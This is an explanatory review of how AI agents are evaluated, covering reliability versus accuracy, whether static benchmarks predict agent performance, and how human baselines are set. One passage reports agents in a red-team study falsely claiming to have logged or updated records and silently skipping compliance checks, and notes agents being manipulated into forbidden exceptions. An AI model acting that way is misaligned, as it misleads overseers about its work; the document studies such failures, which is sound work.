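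Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark, so their scores might differ considerably with another. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn that an agent can fail because the harness is broken or the task is ambiguous, rather than because the model lacks the ability. A reliability score therefore describes the model and harness together.

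### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker looks for the agent's weakest point and can often try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (the attacker's pass@100). An agent that resists 99% of attacks could therefore still be unsafe for public use.

Rabanser and colleagues did not test how agents respond to attacks. On Tau-bench, they had a model check whether agents made forbidden exceptions after emotional appeals or false claims of authority. But the simulated customers were meant to make requests rather than find weaknesses, so a good result would be weak evidence that an agent can resist someone trying to trick it.

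Bousetouane (2026) describes a direct test in *Human-on-the-Bridge*. Human experts write traps for an agent, and a language model then uses them in 50-turn conversations, ten for each set-up. The study covers 470 conversations in finance, healthcare and code generation.

Some agents claimed to have logged or updated a record without calling the tool for it, and some skipped a required compliance check without saying so. Both failures are visible in the history of tool calls, but a grader that reads only the agent's replies would miss them. Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the testing software, so independent researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on its scores.

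### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' accuracy rose substantially over 24 months while their reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on Tau-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. They found the clearest progress in safety and in calibration, which is how closely an agent's average confidence matches its success rate.

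In the tracker, more accurate agents still almost always have higher overall reliability scores, and the correlation between accuracy and reliability is about 0.92. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

About three quarters of that relationship comes from predictability, which depends partly on accuracy. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.43 if it solves 30% of its tasks and 0.83 if it solves 80%, even though it is no better at recognising its own failures. Some of the rise in overall reliability may therefore be a side effect of higher accuracy. Consistency and robustness correlate less strongly with accuracy, at about 0.54 and 0.31.

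A comparison of two OpenAI models gives a more favourable picture. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* report the models' scores on the 26 airline tasks.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.872 | 1.000 |
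| Successful runs | 47 of 78 | 62 of 78 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 6 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| Tasks solved every time | 12 or 13 of 26 | 18 or 19 of 26 |

The last three rows are calculated from the published scores, assuming three runs of each task. Three runs fit the scores exactly, although the study describes five.

Outcome consistency barely rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, and the whole difference comes from one task. But GPT-5.5 solved about 70% of the tasks every time, compared with about half for GPT-5.2, an increase as large as the increase in accuracy. Reliability has therefore kept pace with accuracy when measured by how many tasks a user can expect the model to solve every time, but not when measured by outcome consistency. With only 26 tasks, either result could partly be due to chance.

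Reliability would stop being a separate concern if agents were accurate enough, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

They acknowledge that agents would be fully reliable in about three years if the present trend continued linearly. They expect slower progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. No agent in the tracker has an overall score above 0.87, so the data can't yet show which projection is better.

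### The inconsistency of people

People are inconsistent too. A clerk might grant a refund on Monday and refuse the same request on Friday, so it may be unfair to expect an agent to succeed in all eight attempts at a task.

Neither Tau-bench nor the Princeton study had people repeat the same tasks, so there is no human pass^k to compare with the agents' results, which is a reasonable objection to any claim that agents are less consistent than people. Rabanser and colleagues cite a human accuracy of over 90% on GAIA, but average accuracy doesn't show how consistent people are, since a group averaging 90% could have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%.

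A human pass^k would also be harder to measure. An agent normally starts each run with no memory of the last one, whereas a person remembers the task and will probably do it better the second time. Researchers could wait several months between attempts or use different tasks of the same kind, but either would make the comparison less exact.

The objection matters less to someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised. A bank that can tolerate at most one wrong payment in 10,000 needs an agent that meets that standard, however often its staff make mistakes.

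It also matters whether an agent asks for help when it is likely to fail. On Tau-bench, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating their successes from their failures. One measure is the probability that a model states higher confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.567 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.720, so the newer model's confidence gives a supervisor a more useful warning, but it would still often be higher for a failure than for a success.

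## Whether general scores predict agent scores

A general test whose questions involve no planning could still help someone choose an agent, as long as it ranks models in roughly the same order as an agent benchmark does. Researchers can check this transfer premise by giving the same models both kinds of test. Some studies find almost no relation between general and agent scores, but another uses 100 ordinary test questions to predict agent scores to within about four points.

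Most of these studies report a Pearson correlation. It is 1 if the models' scores on two tests lie on a rising straight line, −1 if the line falls, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Some report a rank correlation instead.

### Similar general scores, very different agents

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports the results least favourable to the idea that general scores predict agent scores. The paper looks for tests that developers can use early in training to predict whether a model will become a good agent. It collects general scores for the base versions of 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and agent scores for the finished versions.

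The five general tests were MMLU, BBH, GSM8K, the harder mathematics test MATH, and EvalPlus, in which a model writes short programs. The four agent tests were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (work on a computer's command line) and the retail and airline parts of Tau2.

Six of the models scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU but differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-235B had the highest MMLU score but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many of the others. GLM-4.5 scored below 80% on GSM8K, yet it was about as good at repairing software as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which both scored above 92%. Most of the correlations between the five general tests and the four agent tests were negative.

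Model rankings were somewhat more consistent across the agent tests. GLM-4.5 was near the top on all of them, and Kimi K2 and LongCat-Flash were near the top on most. Qin and colleagues suggest that these models have a general "agentic ability". They think general tests don't measure it because a model answering a single question never has to act, read the result and adjust its plan.

Another possible explanation is that the study compares a base model's general score with a finished model's agent score, and a lot of training happens in between. Two developers could start from equally good base models and train only one of them to use tools. Their agent scores would then differ even if the general test had measured the base models perfectly. The study's comparison is fair for a developer who has to judge an unfinished model, but someone choosing between finished models would want both scores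 to come from those models.

The scores also come from the developers' own reports, so the test conditions varied. Qin and colleagues used results from the same harness where they could, but some scores were missing, and the number of models differs between correlations.

Even 12 models is a very small sample. If two tests were unrelated, 95% of samples of that size would still produce correlations between −0.57 and 0.57. A high p-value means only that the data don't rule out a correlation of zero. With so few models, they don't rule out a moderate positive correlation either, so the high p-values are not a further sign of a weak relation, as Qin and colleagues take them to be. The 20 correlations are also not separate pieces of evidence, because they all describe the same 12 models.

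### How a narrow range hides a correlation

Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on MMLU and GSM8K, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified ran from around 20% to over 60%. A narrow range of scores on one test can make a strong relationship between two tests look weak, an effect called range restriction.

If general and agent scores have a correlation of 0.80 across all models, from the smallest to the largest, then general scores account for 0.80² = 64% of the variance, a measure of spread, in agent scores. Everything else, such as training with tools, accounts for the other 36%.

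If we keep only models with similar general scores, so that the spread of those scores shrinks to a quarter of its original size, general scores contribute 0.64 × (1/4)² = 0.04 to the variance of the agent scores, while everything else still contributes 0.36. General scores therefore account for 0.04 out of 0.40, or a tenth of the variance, and the correlation is √0.10, or about 0.32.

In general, if r is the correlation over the full range and u is the remaining share of the spread, the new correlation is

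ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

| Remaining spread of general scores | Full correlation 0.80 | Full correlation 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| A quarter | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| A tenth | 0.13 | 0.07 |

In the worked example, the agent scores keep 63% of their original spread, while the general scores keep only 25%. The data from Qin and colleagues follow a similar pattern. GSM-Agent is a more extreme case, since GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 scored almost the same until they had to search for the facts themselves.

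The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line and that agent scores vary equally around it at every level. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, so the numbers in the table are only a rough guide.

Range restriction also doesn't readily explain why most of the correlations were negative, because it weakens a positive correlation but does not reverse it. If the true correlation were 0.32, a sample of 12 models would show a negative correlation about one time in six. The choice of models may have contributed, since a model that is poor at everything rarely becomes well known enough for such a study, and leaving out those models lowers the correlation among the rest. Some developers may also have concentrated on agent tasks at the expense of general ones.

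The low correlation matters to a company choosing among leading models, because their scores fall within this narrow range. A difference of a point or two on MMLU should count for very little in that choice. The same is true of BBH, on which recent base models also score close together. But a low correlation among leading models does not show that general ability is irrelevant to agents, since a model that scored 40% on MMLU would probably make a poor agent.

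### A static test made from agents' work

Qin and colleagues offered a rival test, APTBench. It has 5,982 questions, which they made mostly from records of people and agents successfully completing software and research tasks. In a typical planning question, a model reads the task and the first few steps of a successful run, then chooses the best next step. In one printed example, the agent has just changed some code and should now rerun its script to see whether the fault is gone. The wrong options are steps the agent took later in the same run.

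APTBench scores correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified scores than general test scores did. APTBench also uses a fixed question-and-answer format, so if the result holds up, the format limits prediction less than the subject matter of the questions does.

However, the comparison favours APTBench in a few ways. Four of the 12 models were excluded because their base versions are not public, so the two sets of correlations do not cover the same models. Many of the software questions also come from SWE-bench Lite, which is drawn from the same benchmark as SWE-bench Verified. This shared source could raise the correlation, but it can't explain why the web research questions also correlated well.

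APTBench also predicts GLM-4.5's agent score poorly. GLM-4.5 was one of the best models on SWE-benchVerified, but it averaged only 40.3% on APTBench's software questions, slightly below the 41.6% of the far smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. It scored zero on one type of question, in which a base model reads a very long record and has to write the next command exactly. When Qin and colleagues left out the longest questions, the correlation with SWE-bench Verified rose. Their reason, that some base models handle long inputs badly, is plausible, but they seem to have decided to leave these questions out after seeing the results.

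### Tests with long documents and images

A static test on long documents should be more likely to predict agent scores, because an agent's input includes its tool descriptions and the results of everything it has done so far, which can run to tens of thousands of words. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) gave ten models three static tests on long documents. They then ran the same models on General AgentBench, a set of 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks for search, coding, reasoning and tool use.

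The reported correlations were consistently weak. The main exception was between MRCR, a static test of keeping track of repeated references in a long text, and the reasoning tasks, which mostly involve finding and calculating figures in long documents without tools. Scores on the static tests barely predicted performance in coding or tool use.

These correlations are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues correlated the score gaps between pairs of models rather than the models' scores. Their description suggests that they used the size of each gap without its direction. If so, two tests that ranked the models in opposite orders could have a perfect correlation. The method would also make ordinary correlations look weaker. For normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.50 would shrink to about 0.22.

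Li and colleagues publish average scores, which allow a simpler check. They ran the agent tasks both with only the tools meant for each task and with the tools for all the tasks pooled.

| Average scores compared | Correlation, ten models | Without GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Static tests and agent tasks with their own tools | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Static tests and agent tasks with pooled tools | 0.46 | 0.21 |
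| Agent tasks with their own tools and with pooled tools | 0.83 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 did well on everything, and leaving it out lowers all three correlations. With so few models, none of these figures is precise. The last row is still a useful comparison for the other two, because even the same agent tasks rank the models somewhat differently when the choice of tools changes. Nobody should therefore expect a static test to predict agent scores perfectly, and by that standard a correlation of 0.69 is fairly high.

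Agents that use websites or control robots also have to interpret images, which BBH does not test. AgentVQA tests this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about screenshots, photographs and videos, including questions about where to click next on a web page. In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) compared models' rankings on these questions with their rankings on three general tests. The rank correlations were 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images), 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts). They conclude that general tests do not reliably predict agentic competence.

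That conclusion is stronger than the figures justify. If scores are roughly normal, a rank correlation of 0.67 means that the two tests put two models in the same order about three times out of four. The comparisons also used only some of the models and between 150 and 250 questions from each general test, so the exact figures are uncertain.

AgentVQA is also a static test, in which agents don't act. It stands in for agent benchmarks, but Gupta and colleagues checked it against only one, SpatialWorld, a set of simulated environments in which models carry out tasks. For 12 models, scores on AgentVQA's spatial planning questions had a rank correlation of 0.895 with scores on the closest part of SpatialWorld. The correlations were lower for AgentVQA's other subjects, which fits the APTBench result that subject matter is important.

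Gupta and colleagues also examined a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes. On questions about web pages, 78% of the mistakes came from failing to locate the right button or field, and rarely from misunderstanding the task. The percentage is approximate because Gemini itself categorized the mistakes and people checked only some of them. Still, a model could be excellent at the text problems in BBH and fail as a web agent because it clicks in the wrong place.

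### Forecasts from several tests at once

The studies that support the idea that general scores predict agent scores combine results from several tests, instead of correlating one test at a time with agent performance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) extends scaling laws, which developers use to forecast the effect of more training. A normal scaling law relates a model's performance to the amount of computation used to train it. It works only within one family of models, because some developers get better performance from the same computation than others.

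Ruan and colleagues based their predictions on a model's scores on ordinary tests instead of on computation. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, and reduced each model's scores to a few weighted sums, called principal components. The first component alone accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and was close to a general average, like the dominant factor that Kearns found in BBH. The second gave extra weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflected programming. The three together accounted for about 97% of the variation.

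The forecast for a harder task uses these components. If y is the share of the task that a model gets right and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are its three components, then

ln(y / (1 − y)) ≈ b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a.

The researchers estimate a and the three b values from weaker models and then enter the components of a stronger one. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. For example, if each step up in ability multiplies the odds by 2.25, success rises from 10% to 20%, 36%, 56% and 74%. Someone who had seen only the first two values could have forecast the step from 36% to 56%, even though it may look like a sudden leap.

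Ruan and colleagues tested this on agents using AgentBench and AgentBoard, two early collections of agent tasks. They fitted curves only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and got what they call a precise forecast for GPT-4. The programming component contributed most to agent performance. Kearns adds that such forecasts are more accurate than those based on computation or model size.

This result is consistent with the low correlations among leading models, because Ruan and colleagues used models with a very wide range of abilities, where general scores are most informative. Forecasting GPT-4 from much weaker models is also a different task from deciding which of two current models is the better agent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, before developers trained models extensively to act as agents, so the same curves may not work for newer models.

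### PACE's forecast from 100 questions

The most direct recent test of whether general scores predict agent scores is *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), a method from Carnegie Mellon University and Salesforce. It examines whether a hundred cheap static questions could replace an expensive run of an agent benchmark. At the per-task cost the paper gives for Claude Sonnet 4.5, running all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $595.

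They gathered 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The questions came from 19 static benchmarks with nearly 60,000 items in total. These include MMLU and the planning tests PlanBench and ACPBench, but not BIG-bench or its successors. The goal was to predict scores on four agent benchmarks. Two of them, GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, were discussed earlier. The third, SWE-bench Multimodal, covers software faults that users reported with screenshots, and the fourth, SWT-Bench, requires an agent to write tests that expose a fault.

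PACE chooses the questions separately for each agent benchmark, in two ways. The first method takes the questions whose results have the strongest rank correlation with the agent scores. PACE ignores the sign of the correlation, so it can also pick a question that better agents tend to get wrong. The second method favours questions that correlate strongly and also reflect the main patterns in the whole pool of scores.

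A regression then gives each item a weight. In its simplest form, the forecast for a model is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀,

where x is the model's score on an item, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. PACE makes one forecast from each group of items and combines the two.

With so many items and so few models, there is a serious risk of finding patterns that are due to chance. Suppose six of 13 models solve an item that is unrelated to agent performance. The chance that those six are exactly the six best agents is 1 in 1,716. If all 60,000 items were like this, about 35 would still perfectly separate the six best agents from the other seven.

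Song and colleagues guard against this with leave-one-out testing. They set one model aside, choose the items and weights using the other 13, and then forecast the agent score of the model they set aside. They repeat this for each of the 14 models. The lasso, a standard method they tried as an alternative, shows why this is necessary. When fitted to all 14 models, it matched their SWE-bench Verified scores perfectly, but its forecasts for models left out of the fitting had a rank correlation of just 0.15 with the true scores.

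These are PACE's results for the models it had not seen:

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The rank correlations and the share of correctly ordered pairs are more informative than the average error. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified have the smallest average error but rank the models worst, probably because the models' scores on it are so close together that even a poor forecast can't miss by much. The lasso's error there was only 2.8 points, although it could hardly rank the models.

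PACE's rank correlation on SWE-bench Verified is 0.67, the same as the correlation between AgentVQA and MMMU-Pro. Song and colleagues present the PACE figure as part of a successful forecast, while Gupta and colleagues present the AgentVQA figure as a sign that general tests are unreliable. A rank correlation of this size is useful for choosing which models to test further, but not for deciding between two similar ones.

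PACE's success depends partly on a statistical adjustment. An agent benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so luck affects a model's score. Song and colleagues therefore drew many random samples from each benchmark's tasks, recalculated the scores for every sample and fitted the weights to all of them. Without this step, the average rank correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.66, and the correlation on SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.67 to 0.39.

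The 14 models are also less independent than leave-one-out testing requires. Eleven of them share a developer with at least one other model in the set. PACE's forecast for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, uses the scores of Claude Opus 4.5. Leaving out all of a developer's models at once would be a harder test, and a more realistic one for a model from a new developer. Song and colleagues also used held-out models to set some of PACE's options. If they measured its accuracy on the same models, the published results would somewhat overstate that accuracy.

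### Why a forecast can work without measuring planning

PACE's choice of questions suggests that a test can predict agent scores well without measuring the same skills. Of the 100 questions it uses to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, which involves reading and repairing code, 34 come from VisualWebBench, which tests the understanding of web pages from screenshots, and another 29 are visual puzzles. Only seven come from PlanBench, and Song and colleagues count only seven that involve writing code.

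Picture puzzles can help predict how well an agent repairs software, even though the repair work doesn't involve solving them. Song and colleagues explain that the puzzles separate the leading models most sharply, while most of the models can already handle the simple coding questions. An item that every model gets right cannot help predict agent scores, even if it closely resembles the agent's work.

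PACE's selection for SWE-bench Multimodal is even harder to explain by content. The benchmark's tasks come with screenshots, but PACE chose only 25 items with images for it, compared with 65 for the text-only SWE-bench Verified.

PlanBench plays a larger part elsewhere, supplying 22 of the items for SWE-bench Multimodal, 37 for GAIA and 56 for SWT-Bench. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that planning matters for most kinds of agent work. That may be true, but by the same reasoning, visual puzzles would matter for repairing text-only software. The PlanBench items may simply separate these 14 models well.

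Scores on one test can predict scores on another if both depend on a common cause. Better-made models, for example, will tend to do better on both visual puzzles and software repair. In the latent factor model, the correlation between two tests that depend on the same factor is the product of their loadings. If visual puzzles and software repair both have a loading of 0.8 on overall model quality, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if they require no specific skill in common.

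PACE's results are consistent with this explanation. Its average rank correlation was 0.83 with 25 questions and 0.81 with 100. If the forecast depended on measuring several distinct abilities, 25 questions would probably be too few, but ranking models broadly from weak to strong requires much less information.

Such a forecast also can't show what is wrong with an agent. Suppose a new model misses many of the PlanBench items, so PACE forecasts a low score for it on SWT-Bench. Training the model on Blocksworld problems could raise the forecast without making the model any better at writing software tests, so its developer can't conclude from the forecast that it needs to plan better.

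### Conditions under which the forecast should fail

Training on the test material is the clearest way a general score can become a worse predictor of agent performance. A model's score on visual puzzles can reflect its general quality as long as nobody tries to raise that score for its own sake. Once developers train on similar puzzles, the score rises, and a forecast of software repair performance based on it may rise too, even if the agent hasn't improved. A test that closely resembles the agent's work is less prone to this problem, because practising for it is more likely to improve the agent too.

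The forecast may also be less accurate for new types of model. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a model's design or training differs from that of the 14 they used, and they recommend updating the set regularly. For instance, a model trained mainly on agent tasks might be much better at using tools than its static scores suggest, so the forecast would be too low for the kind of model a buyer was looking for.

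Changing the harness or the available tools can change how agents rank while their static scores stay the same. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 60.9% to 48.4% when each task came with its own tools, but only by 47.1% to 45.0% when the tools were pooled. These averages weight the four kinds of task equally. If the seven benchmarks are weighted equally instead, Sonnet 4.5 moves ahead.

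Such changes occur partly because irrelevant tools distract some models more than others. With pooled tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash made about 40% of its calls on Tau2 tasks to tools from other benchmarks. BBH doesn't test for this distraction because none of its questions offer a model irrelevant tools. PACE avoids the problem only because Song and colleagues took all their agent results from a single harness, OpenHands, so its forecasts may not hold for a company that uses different software.

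The model's settings matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0% on AgentVQA with extensive reasoning and 38.2% with none. A general score from one setting is therefore a poor basis for predicting how an agent will perform in the other, which may be used if extensive reasoning is too slow or expensive.

Forecasts also become less useful as static tests saturate, and BBH is already largely saturated. BBH scores agree so closely with MMLU scores that adding BBH to a pool that already includes MMLU would probably improve a forecast very little. BBEH might contribute more, but none of these studies tested it.

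Finally, all of these studies try to predict an agent's average success rather than whether it will succeed repeatedly. Agents with the same average can differ widely in pass^k, so even a perfect forecast of the average would not predict repeated success. Researchers could use PACE's method to forecast pass^k, but they would first need to run every agent task repeatedly for every model, which would multiply the costs that PACE is meant to avoid.

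## Comparing agents with human performance

Even a test that perfectly predicted agents' success would need a fairly comparable human score to show whether agents are better or worse than people. The "human level" on the same benchmark can differ by as much as 40 points, depending on how researchers summarise the results.

### BIG-bench's human raters

Accounts disagree about whether human raters covered every BIG-bench task. Kearns says that relevant experts evaluated every task, both to check the questions and to provide a human baseline. But Schaeffer and colleagues report that the makers of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) excluded tasks without a human baseline, so some tasks must have lacked one.

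systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard*, an online article that summarises the BBH paper, gives the numbers. BBH's makers started with 209 task entries and had 130 left when they checked for human scores. They then removed 45 because nobody had reported a score. At least a fifth of the entries therefore had no human baseline at that point, so Kearns's claim about every task is probably too broad.

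The raters were also probably not experts in every subject. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that on the questions about Hindu mythology, the best rater scored 100% but the average was 61%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Specialists with internet access would probably have averaged higher.

The conditions of the human tests also varied. According to systems-analysis.ru, the wording and content of some tasks changed over the long testing period. Raters answered only a sample of each task's questions and worked for limited periods. Some instructions were hard to follow, which can lower a person's score for reasons unrelated to ability. BBH's creators therefore warned against treating a score above the rater average as proof of human-level reasoning.

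BIG-bench reports both an average and a best human score, which are 67.7% and 94.4% on BBH, a subset of 23 tasks. Codex, an OpenAI model, scored 56.6% when it answered directly and 73.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, about six points above the average rater and about 20 below the best. Chain-of-thought prompting also raised the number of tasks on which Codex beat the average rater from 5 to 17.

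The best rater's score can be partly luck, especially when each rater answers only a few questions. Suppose 30 raters answer ten questions each, and every rater has a 70% chance of answering each one correctly. The chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is 1 − (1 − 0.7¹⁰)³⁰, or about 58%. The best rater may also differ from task to task, in which case the 94.4% is not any one person's score.

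BIG-bench's normalised score provides a third human reference point. It runs from 0 for poor performance to 100 for very good performance. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best models averaged less than 20 when BIG-bench appeared, and gives an expected rather than measured score of close to 100 for human experts.

If 0 stands for random guessing and 100 for a perfect score, the calculation is the same as the correction for guessing. On this scale, the average rater scores 48 on Hindu mythology, and the best model, with a raw score of 76%, scores 68. The model is well ahead of the average rater but still far from the level expected of an expert.

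### The choices behind a human baseline

Researchers have to make at least eight choices when they measure human performance, and each can change the result.

| Choice | How it can change the human score |
|---|---|
| Population | University students may do better on a written test than adults in general |
| Expertise | A programmer can repair software that most people couldn't |
| Sample size | A small group may be unusually good or bad by chance |
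| Pay | A bonus for correct answers discourages careless guessing |
| Time | A short limit turns a test of ability into a test of speed |
| Tools | Internet access helps with factual questions, and a chatbot may answer them outright |
| Instructions | Worked examples help people understand an unfamiliar task |
| Summary | The average, the best and the pooled score can be far apart |

*Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) shows how much a comparison between models and people depends on the people's expertise. It places both on one scale of capability, using results from technical and scientific benchmarks. The average human scores 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, a domain expert 2.54, a committee of experts 2.97 and a top performer 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the database, scores 2.81, which is above the typical domain expert but below the committee.

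The human groups ranked in the expected order when the study isolated technical and scientific benchmarks, so that order may not hold for other kinds of work. A person's rank on this scale is also weak evidence of their planning ability unless the underlying benchmarks require planning.

The right human comparison depends on the decision it will inform. An airline that wants to know whether an agent can handle refunds should compare it with its own trained staff, using the same booking system and rules. The average adult would be a poor comparison, because someone new to the system would do badly for reasons a week's training could remove.

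Giving people and agents identical conditions can favour one side. A language model receives a map as lines of text because text is its normal input. A person given the same lines might sketch the map first, and without paper might fail a problem that would otherwise be easy. The researcher has to decide whether paper is an unfair aid or a normal part of how people solve such problems.

An agent may also choose the right action but fail because the harness expects an unusual command format. Psychologists distinguish performance on a particular test from competence, the underlying ability. A fair comparison has to remove obstacles unrelated to competence for both humans and agents, even if they then work under slightly different conditions.

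### Two human scores on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, a 2025 benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The people who took the test averaged 60%, but every task was solved by at least two of them. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-2 can therefore mean 60% or 100%. A model that scored 80% would do better than the average test-taker but worse than the group's combined result.

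The pooled score of 100% resembles pass@k, except that the attempts come from different people. It is comparable to a model's success over several attempts, or to the combined successes of several models. The 60% score is a better comparison for a model's average score.

A pooled score also rises with the number of people, even if none of them improves. If n people try a task and each has a 60% chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is

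1 − 0.4ⁿ − n × 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose each person has a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of the others, and a puzzle counts as solved if at least two people solve it. The chance that a puzzle counts as solved is then 36% with two people, 91% with five and 99.8% with ten. Real puzzles differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative. But a pooled score of 100% could come from a large group of people who each fail many of the tasks.

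The pooled figure is still useful for checking the puzzles. If at least two people independently solve a puzzle, it is probably solvable and has a sensible answer key, so a model's failure on it is unlikely to come from a broken question. But the pooled figure is not a good estimate of an ordinary person's performance.

### Disagreement with the answer key

A human score can also be low because the answer key is doubtful. To test this, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, collected new human answers for seven BIG-bench tasks and two tests of social reasoning. They drew 30 questions from each and received 2,685 answers, about ten per question, from 117 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific.

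On average, people's answers matched the key only 69.7% of the time. These are the results for the BIG-bench tasks:

| Task | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| Irony identification | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 73% |
| Dark humour detection | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 72% |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 68% |
| Social support | 45% |

In the social support task, people decide whether a remark is supportive. The participants matched the answer key less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. For example, they gave the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average rating of 69.4 on a scale from 0 (definitely unsupportive) to 100 (definitely supportive), but the key lists it as unsupportive.

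A model that matched the answer key on every such question would score 100%, far above the human result, by giving answers that most people did not choose. That score would look superhuman, but the model might only have learned how the task's creator labelled remarks.

Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level from human-like performance. A system is human-level if it gets as many answers right as people do, and human-like if its judgements, uncertainty and mistakes also resemble theirs. Human-level performance is the more useful standard for planning a delivery route, because there is no benefit in reproducing human drivers' errors. An agent that has to judge whether a customer is joking needs to be more human-like.

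These results apply mainly to subjective tasks, which the researchers chose deliberately. They also had people move a slider for each answer option instead of choosing one, which may have changed some answers. The 69.7% should therefore not be taken as an estimate of errors in BIG-bench as a whole.

BBH is less exposed to this problem because, according to systems-analysis.ru, some tasks were rejected by hand, such as those requiring ambiguous judgements of moral permissibility. But it still includes sarcasm, humorous misspellings and judgements about what caused an event. On these tasks, a gap between the human average and 100% may reflect disagreement, while on Boolean expressions it almost certainly reflects mistakes.

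### Standards for human baselines

In 2025, Wei and colleagues published a reporting checklist for human baselines, and several later proposals draw on it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites their work when describing several common faults in these baselines. Samples are often too small, and some developers claim that a model is "above human average" without defining whose average they mean. Some researchers also save money by giving people a shortened test, so the human and model scores come from different sets of questions.

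One remedy is a power calculation, which gives the number of people needed to detect a difference of a chosen size. The margin of error around an average is roughly

2s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of people's scores and n is the number of people. If scores have a standard deviation of 19 points, the margin is about 10 points for 15 people and 5 points for 60. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many people.

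STREAM is a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but its rules for human baselines could apply almost unchanged to tests of planning.

| Subject | Minimum under STREAM | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, with any likely bias |
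| Results | A suitable summary, such as the average | A margin of error, the reason for choosing that summary and any differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources available | Incentives, the time people actually spent and any problems |
| No human baseline | The reason for its absence and another point of reference | Support for the reason, and the uncertainties of the alternative |

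McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the standard with an invented baseline in which fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would beat that average by eight points, but 70% is within the interval, so experts in general could be just as good as the model.

The hypothetical experts have eight hours for the test and earn $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. The baseline would cost up to $24,000 before bonuses, and halving its margin of error would raise this to about $96,000. The cost helps explain why good human baselines are scarce, particularly for agent tasks that take a person several hours each.

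STREAM assesses how well developers report a test, not whether the test is good. A developer could fully describe an unsuitable group of participants and still get credit, though readers would at least be able to see the problem.

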